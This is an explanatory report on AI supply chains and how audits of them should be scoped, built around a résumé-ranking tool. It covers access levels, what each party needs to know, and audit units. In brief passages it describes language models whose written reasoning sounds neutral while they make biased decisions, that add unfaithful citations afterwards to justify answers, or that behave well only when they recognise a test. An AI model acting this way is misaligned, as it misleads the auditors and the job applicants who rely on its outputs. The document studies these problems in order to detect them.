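# What each party in an AI supply chain needs to see, and how to organise audits around it

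## AI supply chains, audits and kinds of access

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that contribute to building an AI system and putting it to use. Usually one company designs the chips, another rents out computers, another trains a model on them, and others build products on the model and sell them. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation *upstream* of another when it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work; the organisation that receives it is *downstream*. They searched public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, starting from 36 large model makers, and found about 9,700 organisations with supply, investment, partnership and similar ties. "Chain" is a loose word for this network because the ties branch and some loop back, as when data from a product's users goes into training the next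 model.

This division of labour makes the finished product hard to check. Each organisation holds a different part of the system and makes different decisions about it, so what an outsider can find out depends on which organisation cooperates and how much. The usual way to check is an audit, and auditors describe how much an organisation cooperates by the kinds of access it gives them.

### A hiring tool, from model to applicant

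Suppose an employer uses software that reads résumés and ranks applicants. The software depends on a general-purpose language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce almost any kind of text. The company that trained the model is the *model developer*. It chose the training data and method and decided when the model was ready for release, but it probably doesn't know about this employer.

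The *system provider* ("downstream provider" in EU law) is the company that turned the model into a hiring product. It sends each résumé to the model with written instructions on how to judge it. It has also added a parser that pulls job titles and dates out of the résumé, a formula that turns the model's answers into a score, and perhaps a filter. The employer is the *deployer*. It chose the product, typed in the job description and set the minimum score for an interview. The recruiter who opens the ranked list each morning is the *end user*. The applicant is the *affected person*. The system helps make decisions about applicants, who may never use it or know that it exists.

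An *auditor* checks part of the supply chain against a claim or a standard, and a *regulator* enforces the law on one or more of the companies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) does not count regulators as part of the chain itself, because they may intervene in it but have so far done little to shape it.

These are names for roles, and one company can hold several. Cen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a provider of models to other firms and the deployer of its own chatbot. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems that a company builds in-house, systems that call someone else's model through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another), and systems that a supplier builds or adjusts for a particular customer. The hiring tool here uses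 an API, but a large employer with its own engineers could be both provider and deployer. Roles can also change after the sale. An employer that *fine-tunes* the model, training it further on its own past hiring decisions, becomes a developer too, according to *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), by the US government agency NTIA. An applicant who polishes a résumé with a chatbot is an end user of the chatbot and an affected person with respect to the hiring tool, and both systems may use the same model.

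If each company checks only its own part of an AI system, the checks can miss discrimination that arises when the parts are combined. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed research and law on hiring software. They explain that a parser that shows no bias on its own may still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. The discrimination then can't be clearly attributed to one company.

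### What an audit is, and who commissions it

An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based check of a system or an organisation against a claim or standard. That claim or standard distinguishes it from a test. Suppose the system provider advertises that its ranking does not depend on an applicant's sex. Running a thousand pairs of résumés through the tool, each pair identical except for the first name, is a test. It becomes part of an audit once someone has decided how large a difference would count against the claim, which version of the tool the claim covers, and what other evidence is relevant, such as logs or training records. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) roughly follows this scheme, with test results as one type of evidence among several.

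Outside AI, auditors have long sorted their work by who does it and for whom. ANSI's *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained*, from the American standards body, gives the usual division:

- An *internal* (first-party) audit is one that an organisation conducts for its own purposes, even if it hires consultants to do the work.
- In a *customer-commissioned* (second-party) audit, a customer examines a supplier. The employer might examine the system provider before signing a contract, and the provider might try to examine the model developer.
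- An *independent third-party* audit comes from a body with no direct relationship to either side, often for the sake of a certificate or to show compliance with a rule.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits by the auditor's independence. The lowest grades are self-review and review by a second team in the same reporting line. Next is review by a separate organisation that the audited company pays, which is where most third-party algorithmic audits now fall. The top grade requires an auditor whom someone other than the audited company appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. A reader of a "third-party" audit report therefore still has to find out who chose the auditor and who paid, and learns even less from the word "audited" alone. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), an early survey of the field, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations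 in or near algorithmic auditing. It described practice as so poorly defined that a company's claim to have had its product audited was difficult to verify.

### What an auditor can reach

The terms for kinds of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI, and much later work follows its definitions.

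With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough to submit one résumé under two names and see whether the ranking changes.

*Grey-box access* adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. For example, the model might answer "interview" to both versions of the résumé, but with a probability of 0.95 for one name and 0.55 for the other. A black-box auditor would see two identical answers and would have to repeat the query many times to notice the gap, which only works if the tool's answers vary. More test data and computing power can thus make up for some missing access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) aims to measure this trade-off.

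*White-box access* is full access to a model's internals, including its *weights* (the numbers set by training) and its *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The auditor can also fine-tune the model or intervene in it while it runs. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) used such interventions to look for bias. To test for gender bias, for example, they first extracted a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to gender. Then they neutralised or removed explicit signs of gender in the test cases, pushed the activations along that direction, and measured how much the model's decisions changed. They ran such tests in simulated judicial trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The decisions depended substantially on protected attributes, even where a standard black-box test suggested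 little or no bias.

One objection is that a model may react to tampering with its activations and still treat every real applicant alike. Cyberey and colleagues partly answer this with a black-box test that altered the text in a different way and also exposed bias that the standard black-box test had missed. This supports the white-box result, but it also means that black-box access would have sufficed for an auditor who knew which alterations to try.

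*Outside-the-box information* covers the documents, data, logs, code and interviews that show how companies built a system and how they run it. An auditor can use it to trace a fault to its origin, such as a training set of past hires in which one group hardly appears. It is separate from white-box access, so an auditor may have all of a model's weights but no record of how they were produced, or have every document but no way to run tests.

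Definitions of these kinds of access differ. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, describes a grey-box investigator as having a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but none of the model's internals. Under Casper and colleagues' definitions, that would be black-box access plus outside-the-box information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts training data as part of white-box access. Anyone who reads that an auditor had "grey-box access" should therefore look for a list of what the company handed over.

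### One fault at five levels

People can describe the same fault at very different levels of detail, called *levels of abstraction*. One such fault is language models' preference for their own writing.

At the lowest level, the fault is a pattern of activations. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) compared a model's activations when its judgements were biased towards its own texts and when they were not, and computed the average difference. Steering the model with this difference shifted its preferences, which suggests that self-preference corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. Only someone with access to the model's internals can describe the fault this way.

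One level up, the concern is how the model behaves. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI became common, had several models write their own versions, and then used the models as judges. With content quality held constant, the major models favoured their own versions over the human ones, with a bias of 67% to 82% on the paper's measure. Black-box access is enough to detect this bias.

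In the whole product, the fault becomes an error rate, measured by how often the tool leaves someone off the shortlist who belonged on it. Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. This figure depends on the product's builder as well as the model, because the builder decides whether to tell the model to ignore where a résumé came from or have it vote together with smaller models. These measures reduced the underlying preference by 17% to 63%.

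For the system provider as a company, the fault lies in the decision to approve the tool for sale. Suppose staff compared scores by sex and race, found no gap and signed off without asking about self-preference, which checks for demographic disparities are not designed to catch. An auditor would learn this from minutes and interviews, but could not learn it by querying the model.

The last party is the rejected applicant. An accountant who wrote a résumé unaided is rejected while an equally qualified rival who happened to use the right chatbot gets an interview, and nothing in the refusal indicates why.

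The link from the activations to the accountant is partly conjecture. The steering result comes from news summaries, not résumés, the hiring rounds were simulations, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. It would also be a mistake to infer results at one level from results at another. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found hardly any racial or gender bias when they gave models résumés in a bare test setting with an instruction to be fair. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white and female over male candidates. The models' written reasoning still sounded neutral. Clearing the hiring product because it passed the bare test would be an *abstraction error*,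 which means treating one examined part as if it stood for the whole.

### Who can see a fault, and who has reason to report it

A party's access depends on its position in the supply chain. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access each type of auditor typically has. A company's own teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Independent researchers, civil society groups and users have only black-box access. A job applicant has even less, because they can't realistically submit fifty variants of a résumé and they never see the score.

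The developer of a leading model competes on capability and speed while also judging whether its own system is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Developers do have some reasons to look for faults, because finding one early costs less than an incident, and a good audit can win over cautious customers. But these are mainly reasons to find a fault and fix it quietly, and they give a developer much less reason to tell an employer, let alone an applicant, about it.

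The employer is legally responsible for discrimination, but Sharma and Molamohammadi report that it often receives only a high-level summary of how the tool works, and that vendors see little of how their tools perform at a given customer. They conclude that no single party could audit the integrated system, even if all of them cooperated. This leaves open what several parties could do by pooling what they hold.

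Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this split with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can test whether someone poisoned the training data. The firm can search its logs and stored documents for a corrupted entry or a planted instruction, but cannot inspect the model. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs, and must infer the cause with much lower confidence.

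New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, it puts no duty on vendors, who can decline to take part by citing trade secrets. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute could find only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. The law required employers to show candidates the result but not to stop using a biased tool, so an employer with a bad result had little to gain from publishing it. That may not be the only reason so few audits were found. The researchers also blame the law's narrow definition of the tools it covers, which companies could game, and weak means of enforcement.

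## Working out what each party needs to know

A company's place in the supply chain largely determines what it can see of an AI system, but what it needs to see depends on the decisions it has to make. There is no standard method yet for working out those needs. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), auditors often struggle to get the information they need from the companies that hire them. Those companies may also hand over material the auditor doesn't need, which endangers security and privacy. The first-year tasks of a British consortium launched in 2026 include mapping what auditors need from their clients, according to *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* by techUK, a trade association in the consortium (DSIT is the UK's technology ministry).

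### From the decision to the evidence

In the meantime, one workable procedure is to start from a decision and work back to the evidence for it:

1. Name the decision that the party has to make, and the alternatives.
2. State the claim on which the decision relies, precisely enough for evidence to count against it.
3. Find the least detailed evidence that would settle the claim.
4. Compare this evidence with what the party can see today. The difference is the gap.

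An employer who wants "to understand the model" hasn't completed step 1, because they haven't named a decision, such as whether to let the tool reject applicants without a human reading their résumés.

For step 2, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* offers a template. A claim should name the system or component, its expected behaviour, the conditions, and what result would be acceptable. The conditions matter because an image classifier that copes with noisy pictures may still fail in fog. Without an agreed standard for an acceptable result, people can reach opposite verdicts from the same data. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, software that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The two sides were testing different claims. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positives, meaning people whom the software wrongly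 rated as likely to reoffend, and concluded that the software discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, so that a given score meant about the same risk whatever the defendant's race.

For step 3, it helps to ask whether the claim could still be false given the same evidence. Suppose the claim is that a recruiter reads every résumé that the tool ranks low. Usage logs and a few interviews could settle that, but the model's weights would not help. A promise of "human oversight" in a brochure would not help either, because it only repeats the claim. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), who work for the developer of the system they evaluate, insist on this difference between evidence and assertion in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*. They count a capability as established only under a stated test condition, with a criterion for success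 and a documented point of failure.

Less detailed evidence is usually cheaper, easier to read and less likely to expose secrets, so a request for more detail needs a reason. A party that lacks evidence can sometimes have someone with access examine it and report back, instead of obtaining it directly. It can also narrow its claim or change its decision, for instance by using the tool to sort résumés but not to reject anyone.

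### Seven parties and one hiring tool

The employer has to decide whether to let the tool reject everyone below a cut-off score. It relies on the claim that, with its own job description and cut-off, the tool rejects qualified women and qualified men at rates that differ by no more than a margin set beforehand. A trial on past applicants whom the employer's own staff have already judged would provide suitable evidence, if there are enough of them. The employer doesn't need the model's weights or training data for this. It usually has the vendor's summary of tests done elsewhere, perhaps with a different cut-off, but lacks a trial account, the scores, and a promise of notice when the vendor changes the model. Without that notice, the employer may rely on trial results for a version that is no longer in use.

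The system provider has to decide whether to move its product to a new version of the underlying model. It can run the same résumés through the complete product on both versions and compare the rankings, which takes only black-box access to the model. Explaining a difference in the rankings is harder, because the provider's instructions to the model are one layer among several, and the developer's rules take priority over them. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) calls these layers a "prompt stack" and points out that the parties who write them can't fully see each other's constraints. So the provider also needs notice of changes and a list of the model's known failures.

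The developer decides whether the model is fit for companies that will use it to rank people. Among other things, it needs to know whether the model favours its own writing by more than a set margin. Behavioural tests could settle this for the ranking tasks they cover, and the developer can also look inside the model if a result is puzzling. But it rarely knows how products word their instructions or where employers set their cut-offs, so it may be testing the model on the wrong tasks.

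An auditor decides whether to sign a conclusion and how to word it. If the claim is that the ranking doesn't depend on an applicant's sex, pairs of résumés show how the tested copy behaves. The auditor also needs the settings and the change log to confirm that customers are using the same version. The UK government's list of what auditors may need includes data and model parameters, but also the system's intended limits of use, how the company monitors and repairs it after release, and documents about its management.

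A regulator that suspects unlawful discrimination has to decide whether to act, and against which company. Figures from the employer can show a disparity in outcomes. To trace that disparity to a company, the regulator needs dated settings, change logs and approval records from every company involved, in a form that lets it match one company's records to another's.

The recruiter makes a smaller decision, choosing many times a morning whether to trust a low rank or open the résumé. Comparing the parser's extracted text with the original would show the recruiter if the parser had dropped, say, five years of work history. Reasons written by the model are weaker evidence. Ozturk and Aydiner cite a study of systems that answer from retrieved documents, in which up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning the model had apparently added them afterwards to justify its answer. The recruiter also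 needs to know where the tool tends to fail. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users know best how they will use a system, but may not know about limitations that others upstream have already found.

Finally, the rejected applicant can accept the result, correct a mistake or challenge the decision. They need to check whether the employer relied on correct facts and lawful grounds. At a minimum, they need to know that the employer used a tool, what it recorded about them, the main reasons for the result, and who can change the decision.

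| Party | Decision | Claim | Least detailed evidence | Level of abstraction | Usual access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Release the model for ranking people? | It doesn't favour its own writing beyond a set margin | Tests on ranking tasks | Model behaviour | White-box | How products and employers use the model |
| System provider | Switch to a new model version? | The product ranks résumés at least as well as before | The same résumés on both versions | Whole product | Full for its own code, black-box for the model | Notice of changes, known failures, the developer's rules |
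| Deployer | Let the tool reject applicants? | It treats qualified men and women alike at this employer | Trial on the employer's past applicants | Whole product, effects on people | Ranked lists, vendor's summary | Trial account, scores, notice of changes |
| Auditor | Sign the conclusion? | The ranking doesn't depend on sex | Paired résumés, settings, change log | Whole product, company practice | Grey-box | Proof that customers use the tested version |
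| Regulator | Act, and against whom? | A particular company's choice caused the disparity | Outcome figures, dated logs and approvals | Company practice, effects on people | Grey-box or white-box | Matching records from several companies |
| End user | Trust a low rank? | The tool read and scored this résumé properly | Extracted text beside the original, known failures | One output of the product | Ranked list | Extracted text, known failures |
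| Affected person | Accept, correct or challenge? | The employer used correct facts and lawful grounds | Notice of the tool, recorded facts, main reasons, a contact | One decision and its effects | Refusal letter | Nearly all of it |

No row requires the model's weights. This is partly because of the claims chosen. A developer that wanted to rule out that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test might have to examine the model's internals. Still, most of the missing items are settings, logs and notices that another company in the chain already has or could easily write.

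### What people in the supply chain ask for

A table drawn up without consulting people in these roles may leave out things they know they need. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people at ten private organisations about language models. They spoke to engineers, AI researchers, designers, product managers, business analysts, customer service staff, lawyers, risk officers, and end users with no expertise in AI. Interviews lasted 45 minutes on average. The interviewers asked about daily work and worries about harm before asking about "explainability" and "transparency".

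The most common request was for the decisions behind the model's design (53%), followed by the system's rationale for an output (47%), a basic explanation of language models (24%) and the model's limits (22%). Explanations of an output in terms of its input, and information on how customer data is handled, were each requested by 20%. About 18% wanted to know how developers had decided to evaluate the model, and the same share wanted to be told when a text was machine-generated. Only 9% mentioned tracing errors and outputs back to their origin, and 2% mentioned fairness figures.

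These percentages must refer to a group smaller than 71, since no whole number of people out of 71 comes to 2%. Some of the subgroups are tiny. All end users reportedly wanted to know who had created the model, but the overall figure for that item is 2%, so there can only have been one end user.

The differences between groups are more informative than the numbers. Developers, researchers and quality assessors wanted technical detail to choose a model, debug a system or spot possible harms. Designers and product managers talked more about what to tell other people, such as customers whose acceptance they needed or an ethics board that wanted proof that data was handled properly. End users wanted to judge whether the company was trustworthy. A quality team said it needed to know about customers and end users to test for social biases, but couldn't get this information from its position in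 the chain. The table above shows the same gap for the developer.

*Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same 71 interviews in more detail, although it puts the number of organisations at 12. Forty-eight of the participants worked for just two companies that provide language models. The researchers recruited through their professional network and found no developers of foundation models, the large general models that others build on. The sample therefore can't show how common a need is across the industry. It also can't show what applicants or patients want, because everyone in it either worked on language models or used them.

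People can only ask for what they know about. Several deployers said they were unaware of the harms AI systems might cause, and so couldn't ask for relevant information. The wording mattered too. Developers brought up customers' data rights when they talked about training a model, but not when they talked about transparency. Balayn and colleagues conclude that disclosure duties can't rest on perceived needs alone, since earlier research had identified many items that no participant mentioned. The employer's trial in the table, for example, depends on fairness figures that hardly anyone in the study asked for.

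Practitioners can also identify requirements that the literature has missed. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* drew 43 audit requirements from 74 publications and put them to 128 practitioners. The practitioners mostly agreed with these requirements and raised another that the researchers had not drawn from the publications, about external components and dependencies in the supply chain.

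*Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) is a better source on what affected people need to know. Its 24 participants were recruited through a job agency and an apartment complex where mainly retirees live. Each had to decide whether an institution should adopt an AI system, either one that predicts job prospects or a health wristband for older people in care. They could question a researcher freely for 15 minutes, and for another 15 with a list of sample questions. Those who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. A worried job applicant may therefore want to know why the employer uses the tool at all, which no description of the model would explain. The study is small, and its participants were judging a proposal, so someone who has just lost a job opportunity may ask different questions.

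### Where typical access falls short

Besides listing typical access, Vadlamani and colleagues give examples of each kind of auditor's work. The last column below applies these examples to the hiring tool.

| Auditor | Typical access | Examples of work | What is missing for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal teams | White-box | Audit training pipelines and data, run safety tests | The provider's team has no such access to another company's model |
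| Trusted third parties | Grey-box | Assess documents and evaluation methods, test safety or fairness | Internal signals don't show which version customers use |
| Regulators | Grey-box or white-box | Check compliance, review documents or logs | Access to one company doesn't reveal another's part |
| Outside researchers and civil society | Black-box | Probe inputs and outputs for bias or unsafe behaviour | They may be unable to query a product sold only to employers |
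| Users | Black-box | Report failures met in everyday use | Applicants never see the output they would have to report |

The list summarises common arrangements, so its third column shows the work that existing access allows. The procedure above starts from the work and derives the access it needs, so the two can give different answers. Black-box access would be enough for the employer's trial, but an employer may not have even that for test résumés. A developer can't learn from white-box access what happens to applicants. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests may not produce.

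Documents and logs are also listed under grey-box access, although they are outside-the-box information. Access also varies within a role. Hopkins and colleagues observe that large business customers can put considerable pressure on model providers. A small employer that faces the same decision and needs the same evidence may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

### Full disclosure or disclosure by role

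One response to these gaps would be to disclose as much as possible to everyone. The best reason for this is that people can't request information they don't know exists, as the deployers in the interviews showed. A second reason is that whoever selects the information may not be trustworthy. Balayn and colleagues report two participants who said that suppliers could send misleading signals because they need to win customers' trust and protect trade secrets. They also cite research on companies that publish information selectively to give a skewed impression of what a system can do.

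The interviewees objected that disclosure could expose customers' confidential data and business secrets, or help attackers. They added that technical details are hard to report accurately while models change so fast. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they don't rule out giving some outsiders access. An auditor bound to secrecy, for example, could examine a file that would be dangerous to publish.

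Overload would remain an objection even if there were no secrets. The supply chains in the 2025 paper involved more than five organisations and at least twenty people, and no recruiter could read and judge all their documents. More explanation may make matters worse. In the study by Schmude and colleagues, participants grew more confident after hearing explanations, but had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how well they understood it. Schmude and colleagues also cite an earlier study of an automated financial adviser, in which explanations based on the weight of each input factor neither improved users' understanding nor helped them trust the adviser to the right degree.

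The opposite view is that each party should get only what its role requires. Balayn and colleagues recommend tailoring documentation to each reader, to limit overload, privacy breaches and leaks of trade secrets. They also suggest that parties close to each other in the chain should build well-informed trust, while more distant ones rely on the checks made by the parties between them. The employer would examine the system provider, and trust it to have examined the model developer.

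This saves much work, but it fails if the provider never made the check. A product manager in the same interviews said teams trust that a problem is "someone else's problem down the line", so nobody deals with it. Strictly limiting what each role sees also makes it harder to find faults that arise only when parts are combined. A customer in the study wrongly distrusted a whole service because it didn't understand that a filter could catch the model's bad outputs. Someone who sees only the filter could wrongly trust the whole service.

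A simplified account can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. A vendor could honestly cite the bare test by Karvonen and Marks and leave out the bias that appeared under realistic conditions. A summary should therefore lead its reader to the same decision as the full evidence would. Only someone who has seen that evidence can check this, and that person should have no stake in the answer.

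Disclosure by role is the more practical of the two views, but only with safeguards against selecting the wrong information. A summary for the employer should give the version and conditions tested, list what nobody tested, and explain how to request more. An independent auditor should be able to compare the summary with the underlying records. It remains unsettled who decides what each role requires, and Balayn and colleagues leave this open both inside companies and for regulators. Suppliers benefit from a short list of requirements, and their customers may not know what belongs on it, which is a reason to involve people independent of both.

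## Choosing what to examine: part, model, system or company

The auditor of the hiring tool could examine the résumé parser, the language model, the finished product as one employer uses it, or the company that sells it. The auditor's choice is the *unit* of the audit, and the findings apply only to that unit.

A workable rule is to examine the smallest unit that contains everything that could make the claim false. To check that the parser reads dates correctly, an auditor needs only the parser. To check that the ranking treats men and women alike at one employer, the auditor needs the whole product with that employer's job description and cut-off. If the vendor claims that it tests every update before release, the auditor needs to examine the company, because a test of the product can't show how staff approved it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026)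 reports that aerospace certification works in a similar way, in that a system-level fault calls for a system-level test.

### What each unit leaves out

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of audit for companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. A model-level audit checks, for example, whether the company's tests reveal the model's dangerous capabilities and whether its filters withstand attacks. This audit gives the most direct evidence about the model, but it is the most expensive, and it goes out of date fastest because attackers keep finding new techniques. It also doesn't cover theft of the model.

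A system-level audit covers the controls around the model, such as access rights, logging, monitoring and incident response. It can show whether staff would notice a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions and on what information. They are the cheapest, and their findings last longest, but they can miss what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company whose data was breached in 2017. It had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it had not patched known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited.

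Applied to the hiring tool, the choice looks like this:

| Unit | A claim it can settle | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Part | The parser reads dates correctly | What the rest of the product does with the dates |
| Model | The model doesn't favour its own writing on ranking tasks | Instructions, filters, scoring formula, cut-off |
| System | The product shortlists men and women alike at this employer | The vendor's other products, other customers' settings, how staff approved it |
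| Company | The vendor tests every update before release | What employers and recruiters do with the product |

An auditor can ask several questions about each unit. Vadlamani and colleagues, following a report by the US standards agency NIST, distinguish six: whether the system performs as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people use it, whether it is safe and secure, whether it complies with the law, and what large-scale effects it has. A reader told only that a product was audited therefore doesn't know which of these questions the auditor asked.

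Auditors have more tools for examining the model than for anything else. Davis and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. But failures can also start in the data, the preprocessing, the surrounding software, the output controls or the way people use the tool, according to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. One practitioner consulted for that paper said failures are "rarely isolated to the model".

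### Four abstraction errors

An audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the risk. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens to audits of frontier developers, all of which can affect audits of other companies too.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved product and taking it to represent the rest. A frontier developer rarely has just one model, and may also run research models that only its staff use, previews for partners, versions trained for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Davis and colleagues discuss an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics that was open about this problem. The auditors covered only one product because they couldn't get the access they needed to audit more, and they stressed the importance of "understanding what we were not auditing".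 Anyone who cited their result as proof that all the company's tools were fair would be making this mistake. A reader can suspect portfolio blindness when a report draws a conclusion about a company without listing its other systems.

*Configuration drift* occurs when someone changes prompts, filters, tools or settings, so that the audited system no longer matches the one in use, even if the model stays the same. This happened with Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic spent a month looking into complaints that answers had got worse, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced them to three changes in the product. One altered how much reasoning Claude Code did by default. Another, meant to make it more efficient, dropped the model's earlier reasoning. The third changed the standing instructions to make answers less wordy. The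 API, through which other companies' software reaches the models, was not affected.

An auditor who tested the models through the API during those weeks would have missed all three problems. This is the company's own account, and the problems affected quality, but an API test could also miss a weakened safety filter in the product. The warning signs in an audit report are missing version numbers, dates or settings, or no explanation of how the auditor confirmed that customers were using the tested configuration.

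Brundage and colleagues call the third error *non-compositional safety and security*: safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but still contribute to harm when other software has it carry out a long series of steps with outside tools. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities from doing much damage.

A hiring process can fall below a benchmark that each of its stages meets. US guidelines treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, every stage is above that benchmark, but women get through all three at only about 73% of the men's rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

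Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes largely to failures of integration. Boeing had changed how the control software fitted into the aircraft without adequate review, and the pilots had not been trained to counter the resulting errors. In an AI audit, a warning sign of the same problem is that components were tested separately but the whole system was never tested under realistic conditions.

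The last error is a *boundary mismatch* in security, where a company protects its product well but its trade secrets badly. The public API may have secure logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, while the model's weights and the training infrastructure are much easier to reach. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the product's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies, and they think many similar cases remain unknown. These thefts show that internal security matters, but not that any auditor had wrongly vouched for it. A report risks this error if its security section covers only what customers can reach and omits weight storage, internal code and staff access.

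### The argument for auditing the whole company

In all four cases, the auditor examines one thing while the risk comes from something else in the same company, or from how the parts fit together. Brundage and colleagues conclude that examining the company as a whole is the best way to reach a confident judgement of a frontier developer. An audit may still focus on one model or process, but its report should explain how that part relates to the rest and what the reader must assume for it to be representative.

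They want the lead auditor to combine three "lenses":

- *Models and systems* include models still in development or used only by staff, the filters and instructions attached to them, and safeguards such as user authentication.
- *Computing hardware* covers how much the company has, how secure it is and what the company uses it for. Computing time that nobody can account for may point to an undisclosed training run, or to a company that has lost track of its own activities.
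- *Governance* means how the company decides on development and release, who is responsible for what, how staff respond to incidents, and whether the culture tolerates cutting corners. It also helps the auditor decide how far to trust other evidence. A safety document deserves less weight if its author was under pressure to get a product released.

Examining the company isn't enough on its own. An auditor who read only Equifax's policies could have called that an audit of the company, but would have missed the unpatched software.

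The main difficulty with using all three lenses is practical, because it takes more time, money and access than testing one model. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers still need to develop a standard way to combine the results into one picture of a company's risk. The lowest of their four assurance levels covers one system for a few weeks or months and supports few conclusions about the company. For now, a buyer who reads that an auditor has "audited the company" should ask which models, hardware and decisions the auditor examined.

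### When the harm arises in local use

The proposal covers companies that train frontier models or significantly extend their capabilities, but not firms that only deploy or integrate other companies' systems. It would exclude the employer in the hiring example, and also the system provider unless it significantly extended the model's capabilities. Brundage and colleagues focus on developers because they control a system's basic capabilities and behaviour, and because one improvement by a developer benefits many products built on its model.

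But many harms depend on local decisions. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) provides some of the evidence, in an unusually detailed audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. For each vacancy, the agency's analysts choose search terms and filters, search for candidates on a platform called TalentClue, and draw up a shortlist for the employer. The audit divided this process into seven stages, from the arrival of the vacancy to the employer's decision, and covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies between 2017 and 2022.

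Overall, the results looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, 7.43% of women reached the shortlist against 9.45% of men, so the women's rate was 79% of the men's, just under the US benchmark. For full-time jobs the figure was 76%, while for part-time jobs women did slightly better than men. The data included nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

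An audit of only the company behind TalentClue could not have fully explained the differences in outcomes, because the platform let analysts filter by sex and age, and nobody recorded which filters or search terms they used. An audit of only the agency could not have explained them either, because the vendor did not disclose how its matching worked. The data did not include candidates' qualifications, so Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the software, the analysts and the pool of applicants. The audit shows that outcomes differed, but not that any single component was at fault or that each was fair on its own.

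Galdón-Clavell cites the contrast between the overall figure and the detailed ones as evidence against auditing only the model. It is at least as much evidence that averages can hide disparities. The unit was wide enough, since the overall figure already covered the whole route from registration to hiring, but the disparities appeared when the audit broke the results down by salary, working hours and age. A verdict on a whole company could also hide one bad product among twenty, so an audit of a wide unit still needs separate results for its parts.

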